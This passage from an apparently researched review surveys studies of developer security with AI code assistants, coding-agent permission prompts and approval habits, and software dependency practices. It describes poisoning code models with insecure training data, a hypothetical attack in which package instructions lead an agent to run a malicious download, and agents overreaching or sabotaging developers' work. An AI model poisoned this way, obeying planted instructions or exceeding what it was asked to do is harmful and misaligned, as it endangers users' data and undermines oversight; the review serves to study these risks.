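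Asare and colleagues suggest that Copilot may help with security on difficult problems, but if Copilot made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one they found would still occur more than a third of the time (p = 0.36). Of the 17 participants who got both programs working, eight wrote the more secure program with Copilot and nine without it, about the split expected by chance.

### When the suggestions are insecure on purpose

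An attacker can *poison* a code model by planting insecure examples in its training data, so that it suggests insecure code when a request contains certain words. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 30 professional developers, with an average of ten years' experience, would notice. Ten used a poisoned tool that generated whole snippets from a description, ten used a poisoned tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had neither. The researchers did not tell participants about the poisoning or that the study concerned security.

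The snippet generator led more people to use an insecure key than the completion tool did. All ten of its users encrypted data with an insecure key, nine of them by accepting the tool's suggestion. Eight of the ten people with the completion tool also used an insecure key, but only four got it from the tool. Of the nine people who finished the task without either tool, four used an insecure key.

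The way people worked explains much of the difference. Most users of the completion tool began by searching the web, and many pasted in complete snippets, which left the tool little to suggest. The generator supplied the first draft, and most of its users stayed with it. One developer who avoided the generator on one task said that if she started with it, "I'd end up thinking its suggested code was the only way to go".

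Expertise gave only partial protection. Two of the four generator users who worked in cybersecurity accepted every insecure suggestion. On a database task, the poisoned suggestions had little room to make things worse, because nine of the ten people without a tool wrote code that was open to SQL injection, the same number as with the generator.

Oh and colleagues' results show how little developers can be relied on to catch a bad suggestion. Because the researchers deliberately chose insecure suggestions, the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant leads developers to use insecure code. The researchers also surveyed 238 people, mostly students. Only 12% of those who had used snippet generators said they often trusted the code. The professionals in the laboratory may have been equally wary in principle, but they mostly accepted the suggestions they were given.

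### Professionals who knew that security counted

In the most recent of these experiments, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers through a freelance marketplace and told them that their code would be assessed for both functionality and security. This design addresses two common objections, that the participants were students and that nobody had asked them for secure code.

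Each developer did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account using OAuth, which grants a program access without giving it the user's password. The researchers *counterbalanced* the design, varying which task came first and which one came with Copilot, so that practice, fatigue or an easier task would not favor either condition.

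Every developer completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers wrote working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot, though a single mistake was enough to fail. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's certificate matched its name, so an impostor could pose as the server. Because everyone failed, the experiment can't show whether Copilot changes the chance of getting everything right. It can only compare individual mistakes, which were about equally common with and without Copilot. But Copilot doubled the number of working Gmail programs, all of them insecure, much as Stack Overflow added insecure working solutions in the Android experiment.

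Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their prompts. Five others mentioned it only in words copied from the task description. Mousavi and colleagues later added a request to 38 of the saved conversations, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". For the connection task, Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing name checks. It did much worse on the Gmail task, where it missed several flaws completely.

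Copilot was running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models are much stronger and may avoid many of these mistakes without being asked. The finding that developers did not ask is more lasting, because a better model does not by itself change that habit.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Assistant | Tasks | Measure of security | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
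| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | One C program, two weeks | Severe bugs per line | Little difference |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Stronger Codex | Five short tasks, three languages | Share of answers rated secure | Worse on four tasks |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot | Two C programs, an hour each | Share of possible flaws avoided | No clear difference |
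| Oh and colleagues | 30 professionals | Two poisoned tools | Three short Python tasks | Share with particular flaws | Much worse with the snippet generator |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot on GPT-4o | Two Java tasks, two hours in total | Any misuse of security functions | Insecure either way |

The tasks seem to explain the disagreement among the three student experiments better than the tools do. Each experiment tested a different tool, which Asare and colleagues think is the main reason for the disagreement. But the experiment with the stronger version of Codex had the worse security results, the opposite of what one would expect if the tool were decisive. The experiments that found little difference used only C, and Perry and colleagues' single C task was also inconclusive.

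In C, many security bugs are slips, such as a forgotten check, and the early models made them about as often as students did. In code that uses encryption or databases, security often depends on one choice, such as a library or a setting. A suggestion already contains that choice before the developer has thought about it, so a bad default goes straight into the program.

Results also depend on the measure, since a program can have fewer bugs per line and still fail a test that allows no mistakes. The samples are so small that "no clear difference" may only mean that the researchers couldn't detect one. Professional experience probably explains less than one might hope, given how the professionals did in the Android, poisoning and Java experiments.

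### Working code and misplaced confidence

Developers in these experiments tended to treat code as finished once it worked. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study received a suggestion that failed because a line was missing, used the error message to fix it, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed. Despite this care, the code was insecure, and none of the tests covered security. Four of the ten people who used the poisoned snippet generator were not confident that they understood their code, but they submitted it after checking that it did what the task required.

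Ordinary tests can't show whether code is secure because they mostly use ordinary input. A database function that is open to SQL injection works normally until someone enters malicious input. Coding agents may well have the same problem, since they typically run a project's tests and stop when the tests pass. If no test covers security, the agent stops once the code works, as these participants did.

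It is clearer that developers are overconfident than that AI help makes them more so. Perry and colleagues found that, on every task, participants with an AI assistant rated their answers as more secure than participants without one did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. On the folder task, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. Distrust may lead people to check the assistant's code, or people who know more about security may be both more suspicious and better at the task.

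In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, only three of the 44 developers disagreed that their Copilot-assisted solution was secure, although all of the solutions had flaws. Without Copilot, eight of the 44 disagreed. The difference was in the same direction as in Perry and colleagues' results but was not statistically significant. Most developers were wrong about their code's security in both conditions, so an assistant at most worsens a problem they already had.

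### What a forum shows that a suggestion does not

A forum answer comes with votes, comments and often competing answers, so a reader can see when other programmers object. An AI suggestion usually comes with none of these and already fits the developer's program, so the developer has less to adapt and fewer occasions to read the code closely.

The forum's warnings are inconsistent, though. Acar and colleagues examined 41 relevant Stack Overflow threads that their participants had visited. Ten contained only insecure code examples, and three of those discussed the security implications. Threads with secure examples had a median of 145 votes, against 14 for threads with insecure ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Votes may carry some information about security, although voters probably reward an answer mainly because it solved their problem. One participant was reassured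 to see that "many people seem to have the same problem".

One advantage of an assistant is that a developer can ask it to criticize the code it has just written, and the follow-up request in the Java experiment shows that this can help. But the developer usually has to think of asking, whereas a forum reader may come across an objection without looking for one.

### The limits of short tasks

The researchers picked tasks with known pitfalls, so a failure rate of 50% or 90% does not apply to programming in general. Most participants also worked under a time limit on unfamiliar code that nobody would use. In the Android experiment, nine people mentioned security during the connection task but gave up on it because it seemed too difficult or slow for a study. They might have persisted if they had been building a real app for customers.

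At work, a colleague or a security scanner might catch the mistake before release. Laboratory studies don't include these checks, but earlier research that Perry and colleagues cite found that flawed snippets do reach published apps.

A session of an hour or two also can't show how a habit develops. Nineteen of the 25 participants in Asare and colleagues' experiment were using Copilot for the first time. After a year, they might have learned which suggestions to distrust, or they might have stopped reading the suggestions. It is also getting harder to find developers for the comparison group. Mousavi and colleagues excluded five people for breaking the rules, including some who appeared to have used AI on the task they were supposed to do without it.

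## Experiments and usage logs on approving agent actions

Long before coding agents existed, researchers studied how people respond to repeated security prompts, mostly browser warnings and phone permission requests, and found that attention fades quickly.

*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that used brain scans to measure habituation. Participants responded less to a security warning the second time they saw it, and less again with each repetition. The drop was larger for security warnings than for general software. People who have learned to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore similar ones elsewhere, but attention recovers after a period without warnings.

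People also dismiss warnings that they don't understand. According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies find that users dismiss security notifications more often than they should, and researchers attribute this to habituation or to confusion about what the warning means. Studies of Android phone permissions, which Salerno and colleagues cite in their work on coding agents, likewise found that users paid limited attention and had limited understanding. Fewer prompts might restore developers' attention, but they won't help a developer who can't tell what a long command does.

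### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The most direct test with coding agents is an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

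Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this difference, but so could tiredness or eagerness to finish a paid job. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

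Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit from other software, trusted the agent, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also ran the same 1,053 commands through auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers approved 800 of the blocked commands and refused the other 137. They also refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

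| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. Human review alone would have stopped 13.6%.

As a second check, testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that it blocked but only 5.2% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.005), although that calculation treats every session as independent, and many testers may have seen the same few commands. The most likely explanation is that the commands the classifier misses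 often look harmless to people.

At 50 prompts per session, 1,053 people would have to answer more than 52,000 prompts to produce the six extra refusals. In real work, each catch would presumably take many more prompts, since few sessions contain a clearly dangerous command.

However, these testers were answering prompts constantly. A developer who sees one prompt a day, because the classifier has handled the rest, might read it properly. The research on warnings offers some evidence for this, since attention recovers after a break, but the experiment did not test people who saw prompts so rarely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

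### How far to trust the experiment

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer whose own files are at risk. This probably makes people look more careless than they are. Other features of the experiment make them look more careful. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make the danger less obvious.

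Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, imagines a less obvious attack in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a malicious package that sends out the developer's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. Most people would probably also approve the command if prompted.

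It isn't entirely clear who the testers were. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but the caption of a chart that Willison reproduces calls them "paid developers". Professional testers may know less about shell commands than developers do, and so may find dangerous ones harder to recognize.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But in a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode's classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions from the company's staff.

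But the classifier did worse there on real dangerous actions than on the planted ones. It missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had asked for. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some of them. Anthropic concedes that for a developer who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

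Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, so independent researchers should repeat it. The gap between 14% and 89% is so wide that the experiment's flaws probably don't reverse the result for the average user, but the experiment shows very little about the most careful reviewers.

Checking an agent's code and behavior over a longer project also seems difficult. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that most developers failed to notice when an agent sabotaged their work.

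### Letting people write the rules beforehand

If people make poor decisions when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by deciding in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participant had assigned. The other seven were *overreach*, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

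One group decided whether to approve each action. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The last group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

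| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions at a prompt, and they approved most of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

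The popularity of "ask" explains only part of the result, because the group that was asked about every action still did better. If the rule writers had approved overreach at that group's rate of 40%, they would have approved about 80 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Counting the 15 approved automatically, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, almost the same as the other group. So the shortfall comes from their readiness to approve. Yan can't say why they approved more. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk.

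Stricter rules would have helped in at least one category. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without interfering with the assigned tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They couldn't have known that every such action would be overreach, and "ask" must have seemed prudent.

Both groups with fewer prompts approved a larger share of the overreach they saw, although the difference was small for the group with the model. This is also evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to more careful answers, but 18 prompts in about ten minutes may be too few for habituation to matter much.

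People without software experience refused 60% of overreach when they had to approve every action, while professional testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the actions were so different, but the setting may explain much of the gap. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so they had good reason to keep checking. The prompts also described each action in plain language, whereas the most common approval prompt in coding agents and similar products is a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026).

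Yan's experiment has weaknesses. Yan recruited most of the people who wrote rules after the random assignment had ended, adding participants to that group alone. The result was similar among the 94 people from the original sample, but only 16 of them had written rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers differed statistically from the group that approved everything but not from the group with the model. Some overreach is also harmless. Nearly everyone approved one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

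### What Claude Code's logs record

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in normal use, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the company published earlier, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could reflect different users, a different period or a different way of counting.

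Many users have also written rules that reduce the number of approval prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter, is harmless. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule that allows anything run with an interpreter such as Python. Such a rule approves nearly everything, because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given, including one that deletes files or uploads them.

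Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who have written rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who has written a rule has written a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of all users have written one, which is still a lot of people.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have at some point either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second figure is less alarming than it looks because it combines the most permissive setting with an answer that may cover only one kind of command.

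All of these figures predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans, so developers are probably answering fewer prompts now. When auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little by itself

An approval rate this high may mean that many users are clicking by reflex, as Anthropic argues, but careful users would also approve almost everything if almost every action were harmless.

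Suppose that developers see 1,000 prompts, of which 10 deserve a refusal. This is probably the right order of magnitude. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers many kinds of agents that other companies have built on Claude, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Four imaginary reviewers would then produce these results:

| Reviewer | Bad actions refused, of 10 | Harmless actions refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
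|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Refuses bad actions as often as the paid testers | About 1.4 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | About 0.3 | About 30 | 97.0% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the one who never looks differ by only one percentage point, and both are higher than that of real users. The reviewer who refuses at random matches the logged rate exactly but stops almost no bad actions. The approval rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether people read the prompts. Researchers need to know how often people refuse bad actions, which requires identifying those actions first.

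If about 1% of prompts are bad, most of the real refusals must be for harmless actions. Presumably the developer often wants the job done another way or has changed their mind. The same is true of rejected plans. A plan describes the whole task in plain language before any work has started, so it is easy to find something to change and easy to change it. The 39% rejection rate shows that people don't approve everything Claude proposes, but not that they would refuse more permission prompts if they read them as closely as plans.

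The experiment with the planted command is much better evidence of inattention, because the right answer was known and 910 of 1,053 people got it wrong. Developers' own accounts also suggest inattention. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened 16 agent users for a small experiment in *Options, Not Clicks*. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

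Some bad approvals stem more from what the prompt shows than from inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. In one case, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine command for installing a Python package, and the prompt didn't indicate what the script would do.

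Approval prompts are also frequent enough to make habituation a practical problem. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions contain about 2 million tool calls, an average of roughly 110 per session, of which about 50 are shell commands. Long sessions raise the average, and not every command triggers a prompt. But a developer with no allow rules could easily reach the 50 prompts after which the paid testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands.

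### Watching the agent instead

Developers who stop approving each action may instead watch the agent and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic found some evidence of this in millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, users went from interrupting about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is everything the agent does between consecutive user messages.

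Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same findings, stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but experienced users still let more than 90% of turns finish.

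The figures don't necessarily show that individuals changed their habits. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval comes from people finding the setting they wanted.

Developers usually interrupt an agent for reasons other than spotting a danger. Anthropic reports that in 32% of cases, people interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical context, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the other common reasons Anthropic lists concerns a risky action.

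Baumann and colleagues provide a check from outside Anthropic, although about 69% of their sessions also come from Claude Code. Across the sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They pushed back far more often after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. This pushback followed about 46% of prompts. That figure is approximate because a small language model did the labeling, and it agreed with human judges about 79% of the time. Even if the figure is well off, these developers were not passive. They pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code.

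Developers interrupt an agent disproportionately often when it has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. The tool call that marks this point makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Some of these interruptions may be the same plan rejections that Anthropic counts. Developers seem to be most alert when they can still change the whole approach, which is good for the quality of the work but does less to stop a single bad command partway through.

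The main difficulty with relying on interruptions for safety is that developers rarely have time to stop a leak. In Baumann and colleagues' data, half of the Claude Code turns last less than about 20 seconds, and agents average almost nine tool calls per user message.

The developers in these sessions are probably more engaged than most. They chose to install a new logging tool and make their sessions public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. If a user gave up on the agent's work completely, the session is usually missing from the data.

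### Stated limits and actual settings

In surveys, developers say they set firm limits on agents. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents would never give an agent sensitive data or full control of the machine, and 22% of respondents also said they refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 53% said they restricted what the agent could access.

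Habits look much looser in the logs, where a quarter of sessions start in bypass mode, but this doesn't prove that any developer is being inconsistent. The developers who start in bypass mode may be the ones who never claimed to have strict limits. Suppose 62% of Claude Code's users would say they never share sensitive data, as in the survey, and 48% have a very broad allow rule, the higher reading of Anthropic's figures. Then as few as 10% of users could be in both groups. On the lower reading, there could be no overlap.

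Some of the people in bypass mode may have put the agent in a sandbox. Salerno and colleagues found that 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish sandboxed sessions from others, so we can't tell how many of these developers ran the agent without that protection.

Many developers have probably crossed their own limits without noticing, though. People think of limits as consequences to avoid, such as losing files or leaking passwords, but allow rules are based on which program runs. A developer who would refuse any request to delete files may still have a rule that allows all Python commands, including ones that delete files.

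The best evidence that people also knowingly cross their own limits comes from Yan, who asked participants before a simulated day began whether an assistant should be allowed to take certain actions. In 56 cases, a participant who wrote rules had answered "never" for an overreach action and was later prompted to approve it. They approved it in 24 of those cases (43%), and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. They weren't developers and had nothing real at stake, but they had stated their limits only minutes earlier.

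## Repository records of how people copy, choose and update code

Public code comes with a dated history of changes, so researchers can see what developers did without asking them or watching them work. They can search published programs for code that also appears on a forum. They can read a project's dependency file, which lists the packages it needs, and track how each entry changes. They can also count stars, downloads and the projects that use a package. Most of the records below predate the wide use of coding agents, so they mainly describe people.

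### Forum code in published apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps from Google Play for code from Stack Overflow. They collected 4,019 snippets that used security functions, such as encryption, from the site's Android discussions. Reviewers labeled 1,360 snippets as secure or insecure by hand, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier to label the rest. They converted the snippets into graphs of how the steps in the code depend on one another, and searched the apps for matching graphs.

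About 15.4% of the apps contained at least one of the snippets, and 97.9% of those apps contained an insecure one. Roughly 197,000 apps, or 15% of the total, therefore contained an insecure snippet. The labels were lenient, since code that didn't follow good practice still counted as secure if it wasn't easy to attack.

The 97.9% is a share of apps, and an app counts if it contains even one insecure snippet. Only 1,161 of the 4,019 snippets (29%) were insecure, so developers must have copied some of the insecure ones very often, or copied several snippets into the same app. An app may also contain a snippet because its developer used a package whose author had copied it. In that case, a snippet copied once would count in every app that uses the package.

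Finding the same code in a compiled app and a forum post doesn't show who copied whom. The app's developer and the person who posted the code may both have taken it from a third source. The search also can't show whether developers credited the forum, because credits usually go in comments, which compiling removes. Later corrections are also hard to trace because a pasted snippet has no version number.

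### How packages spread

Developers say in interviews that they look for popular packages, but in repository records, popularity signals are only a moderate guide to use. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found only a moderate correlation between a project's stars and its downloads and installations. This is unsurprising, since a star takes one click and may only be a bookmark.

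Downloads are closer to actual use, but they don't show that anyone chose the package. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) studied 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm. The median project listed 11 packages for its finished program, and those brought in another 150, so other people had chosen more than nine in ten of the packages it installed.

The package is-number, which checks whether a value is a number, spreads this way. According to *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025), it has 25.7 million users on GitHub but only four contributors, and nobody had updated it in six years. Installing eslint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, also installs it. Presumably most of its users have never heard of it, so the best predictor of adoption for a package like this may be whether the author of a popular package has adopted it.

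Developers also install tiny packages on purpose. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) summarizes research by Abdalkareem and colleagues, who classed 16% of npm packages and 10.5% of PyPI packages as trivial, meaning very small or doing very little. The 125 developers they surveyed said they used such packages because they believed them to be well written and well tested. But only about 28% of the trivial npm packages and 49% of those on PyPI had tests. And 18.4% of the trivial npm packages had more than 20 dependencies, so they weren't small once installed.

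Developers disagree about whether using trivial packages is bad practice. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) reports that 23.9% of the JavaScript developers surveyed considered it bad practice, compared with 70.3% of the Python developers. Python comes with more built-in functions, which may make a tiny package seem less necessary.

Trivial packages don't appear to have more known security flaws than others. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) compared the two groups in a sample of 3,220 npm packages and found a negligible difference, with slightly more flaws in the larger packages. But a count of known flaws doesn't include the risk that an attacker will take over a maintainer's account, and each trivial package may add another maintainer for the sake of a few lines that the developer could have written.

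### Bought stars

Sellers offer GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. To find purchased stars, He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched GitHub's public record of events from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One was an account that had starred a single project and done almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts with at least ten projects in common, each starred by at least half of the group within 30 days.

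Real people sometimes behave like this, and sellers' accounts also star projects that didn't buy stars, so as to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only projects that, in at least one month, gained more than 50 suspected fake stars that made up over half of their new stars. Suspected fakes also had to exceed 10% of the project's total stars. This cut the number of suspected fake stars from about 6 million to 3.8 million, spread over 18,617 projects.

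There is no definitive list of fake stars to check the method against, but two tests give it some support. It found 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign that used fake stars. And about 90% of all the projects it flagged were gone from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of a month's stars, but in July 2024 nearly 17% of the projects that gained 50 or more stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. Most flagged projects were short-lived, and many of the deleted ones had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Only 229 of the 18,617 flagged projects had packages in a registry. Fake stars are therefore a danger mostly to people who download programs straight from GitHub, and less so to developers choosing an npm package.

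Bought stars show little sign of bringing real users. The 229 projects had published 738 packages. The median package had 380 stars, but about 70% of the packages had no other package depending on them, and 78% had no dependent public GitHub projects. He and colleagues don't compare these packages with ordinary ones that have as many stars, so it isn't clear how unusual these figures are.

They also tested whether bought stars attract real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars in one month was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but about 0.04% fewer after that. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month. At best, buyers got a small, brief gain in attention. Buying stars may not have caused the later decline, since the buyers may be owners of weak projects.

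### How long old versions stay in use

Developers often keep using a library version long after a newer one is available. Kula, German and colleagues (2017), in *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, traced the dependency files of 4,659 Java projects on GitHub. They found that, across 2,736 library versions, the number of programs still using a version at the end of the study was on average 81.5% of its peak.

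The paper's abstract describes this as 81.5% of systems keeping outdated dependencies, which is a different claim. If five programs use a version at its peak and four still use it at the end, the figure is 80%, whatever those programs do with their other libraries. The most popular versions tended to keep the most users, so popularity can be a sign that people have not left a version rather than that it is good.

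The effort required also affected whether developers updated. After a security warning about one library, its users began moving to a fixed version that required little work. But a library for making web connections grew from 165 to 209 users after a warning. Its replacement had a substantially different design, so switching would have meant rewriting code.

*Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages* (Rahman, Zahan and colleagues, 2024), a newer and much larger study, analyzed 2.9 million packages with data up to 2023 and found big differences between registries. It measured how long each package had gone without the newest version of each dependency, then averaged over the package's dependencies. The mean was 582 days for npm, 166 for Cargo (the registry for the Rust language) and 109 for PyPI. These figures are total days over the life of a dependency, not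 the usual wait before an update, and they include time when a developer deliberately stayed on an older version to avoid changes that would break the program.

The most recent large study, *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), measures how long projects take to adopt a security fix. It followed 832 known flaws in packages on Maven, the main registry for Java. It identified 44,450 cases in which a project was exposed to one of these flaws, and could date the adoption of the fix in 1,677 of them. The median delay after the fixed version came out was 85.6 days. About 85% of these adoptions came after the flaw had appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list.

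These 1,677 cases are only 3.8% of the total, and all of them ended in an update. The typical delay across all exposed projects is probably longer, since some never update. Library maintainers are also responsible for some of the delay. For about 18% of the flaws with complete dates, they released the fix only after the flaw was public, so users had nothing to install until then.

When developers did update, most didn't seem to be reacting to the flaw. Of the 171 update requests and related discussions that Hasan and colleagues sampled and read, only 12 mentioned it. The fix usually arrived as part of a routine update, which helps explain why projects that let a bot propose new versions got it sooner. When Kula and colleagues wrote to projects that still used a flawed library, 11 of the 16 that replied had not known about the flaw.

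### Pinning, by choice and by default

How a developer writes the dependency file partly determines whether new versions arrive automatically. In npm, `^1.2.0` accepts any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, and a fresh installation normally fetches the newest one allowed. This is called *floating*. Writing `1.2.0` alone *pins* the dependency to that version.

Many developers probably accept whatever their tool does by default. The npm install command writes a floating version, while Java projects that use Maven mostly pin. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found that over 60% of projects using Maven's 500 most popular libraries had directly pinned at least one of them to an outdated version. Pinning has become more common in npm since about 2020, which He, Vasilescu and Kästner attribute to growing concern about malicious updates.

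The three researchers tested whether pinning protects a project from such updates. They reconstructed what npm would have installed for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects on five dates over about a year. They did this once with the dependency files as written and once with every direct dependency pinned, assuming that nobody updated the files between those dates.

| Average per project | As written | Direct dependencies pinned |
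|---|---|---|
| Dependencies that still float | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Pinning dependencies to exact versions made projects noticeably more outdated and barely reduced the number of places where a malicious update could get in. Developers can pin only the packages listed in the project's own file, and most of the packages those depend on still float, meaning they can update automatically. The effect also depends on the project's size. The study's statistical model implies that pinning reduces the number of floating dependencies by about a sixth in a project with 50 packages, has no effect at about 498, and increases the number by about an eighth at 2,000.

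Pinning can increase the number because of how npm handles conflicts. If two packages depend on the same third package and both accept a range of versions, npm can often install one copy that suits both. If one requires an exact version that the other can't use, npm installs two copies, and each may bring in its own floating dependencies.

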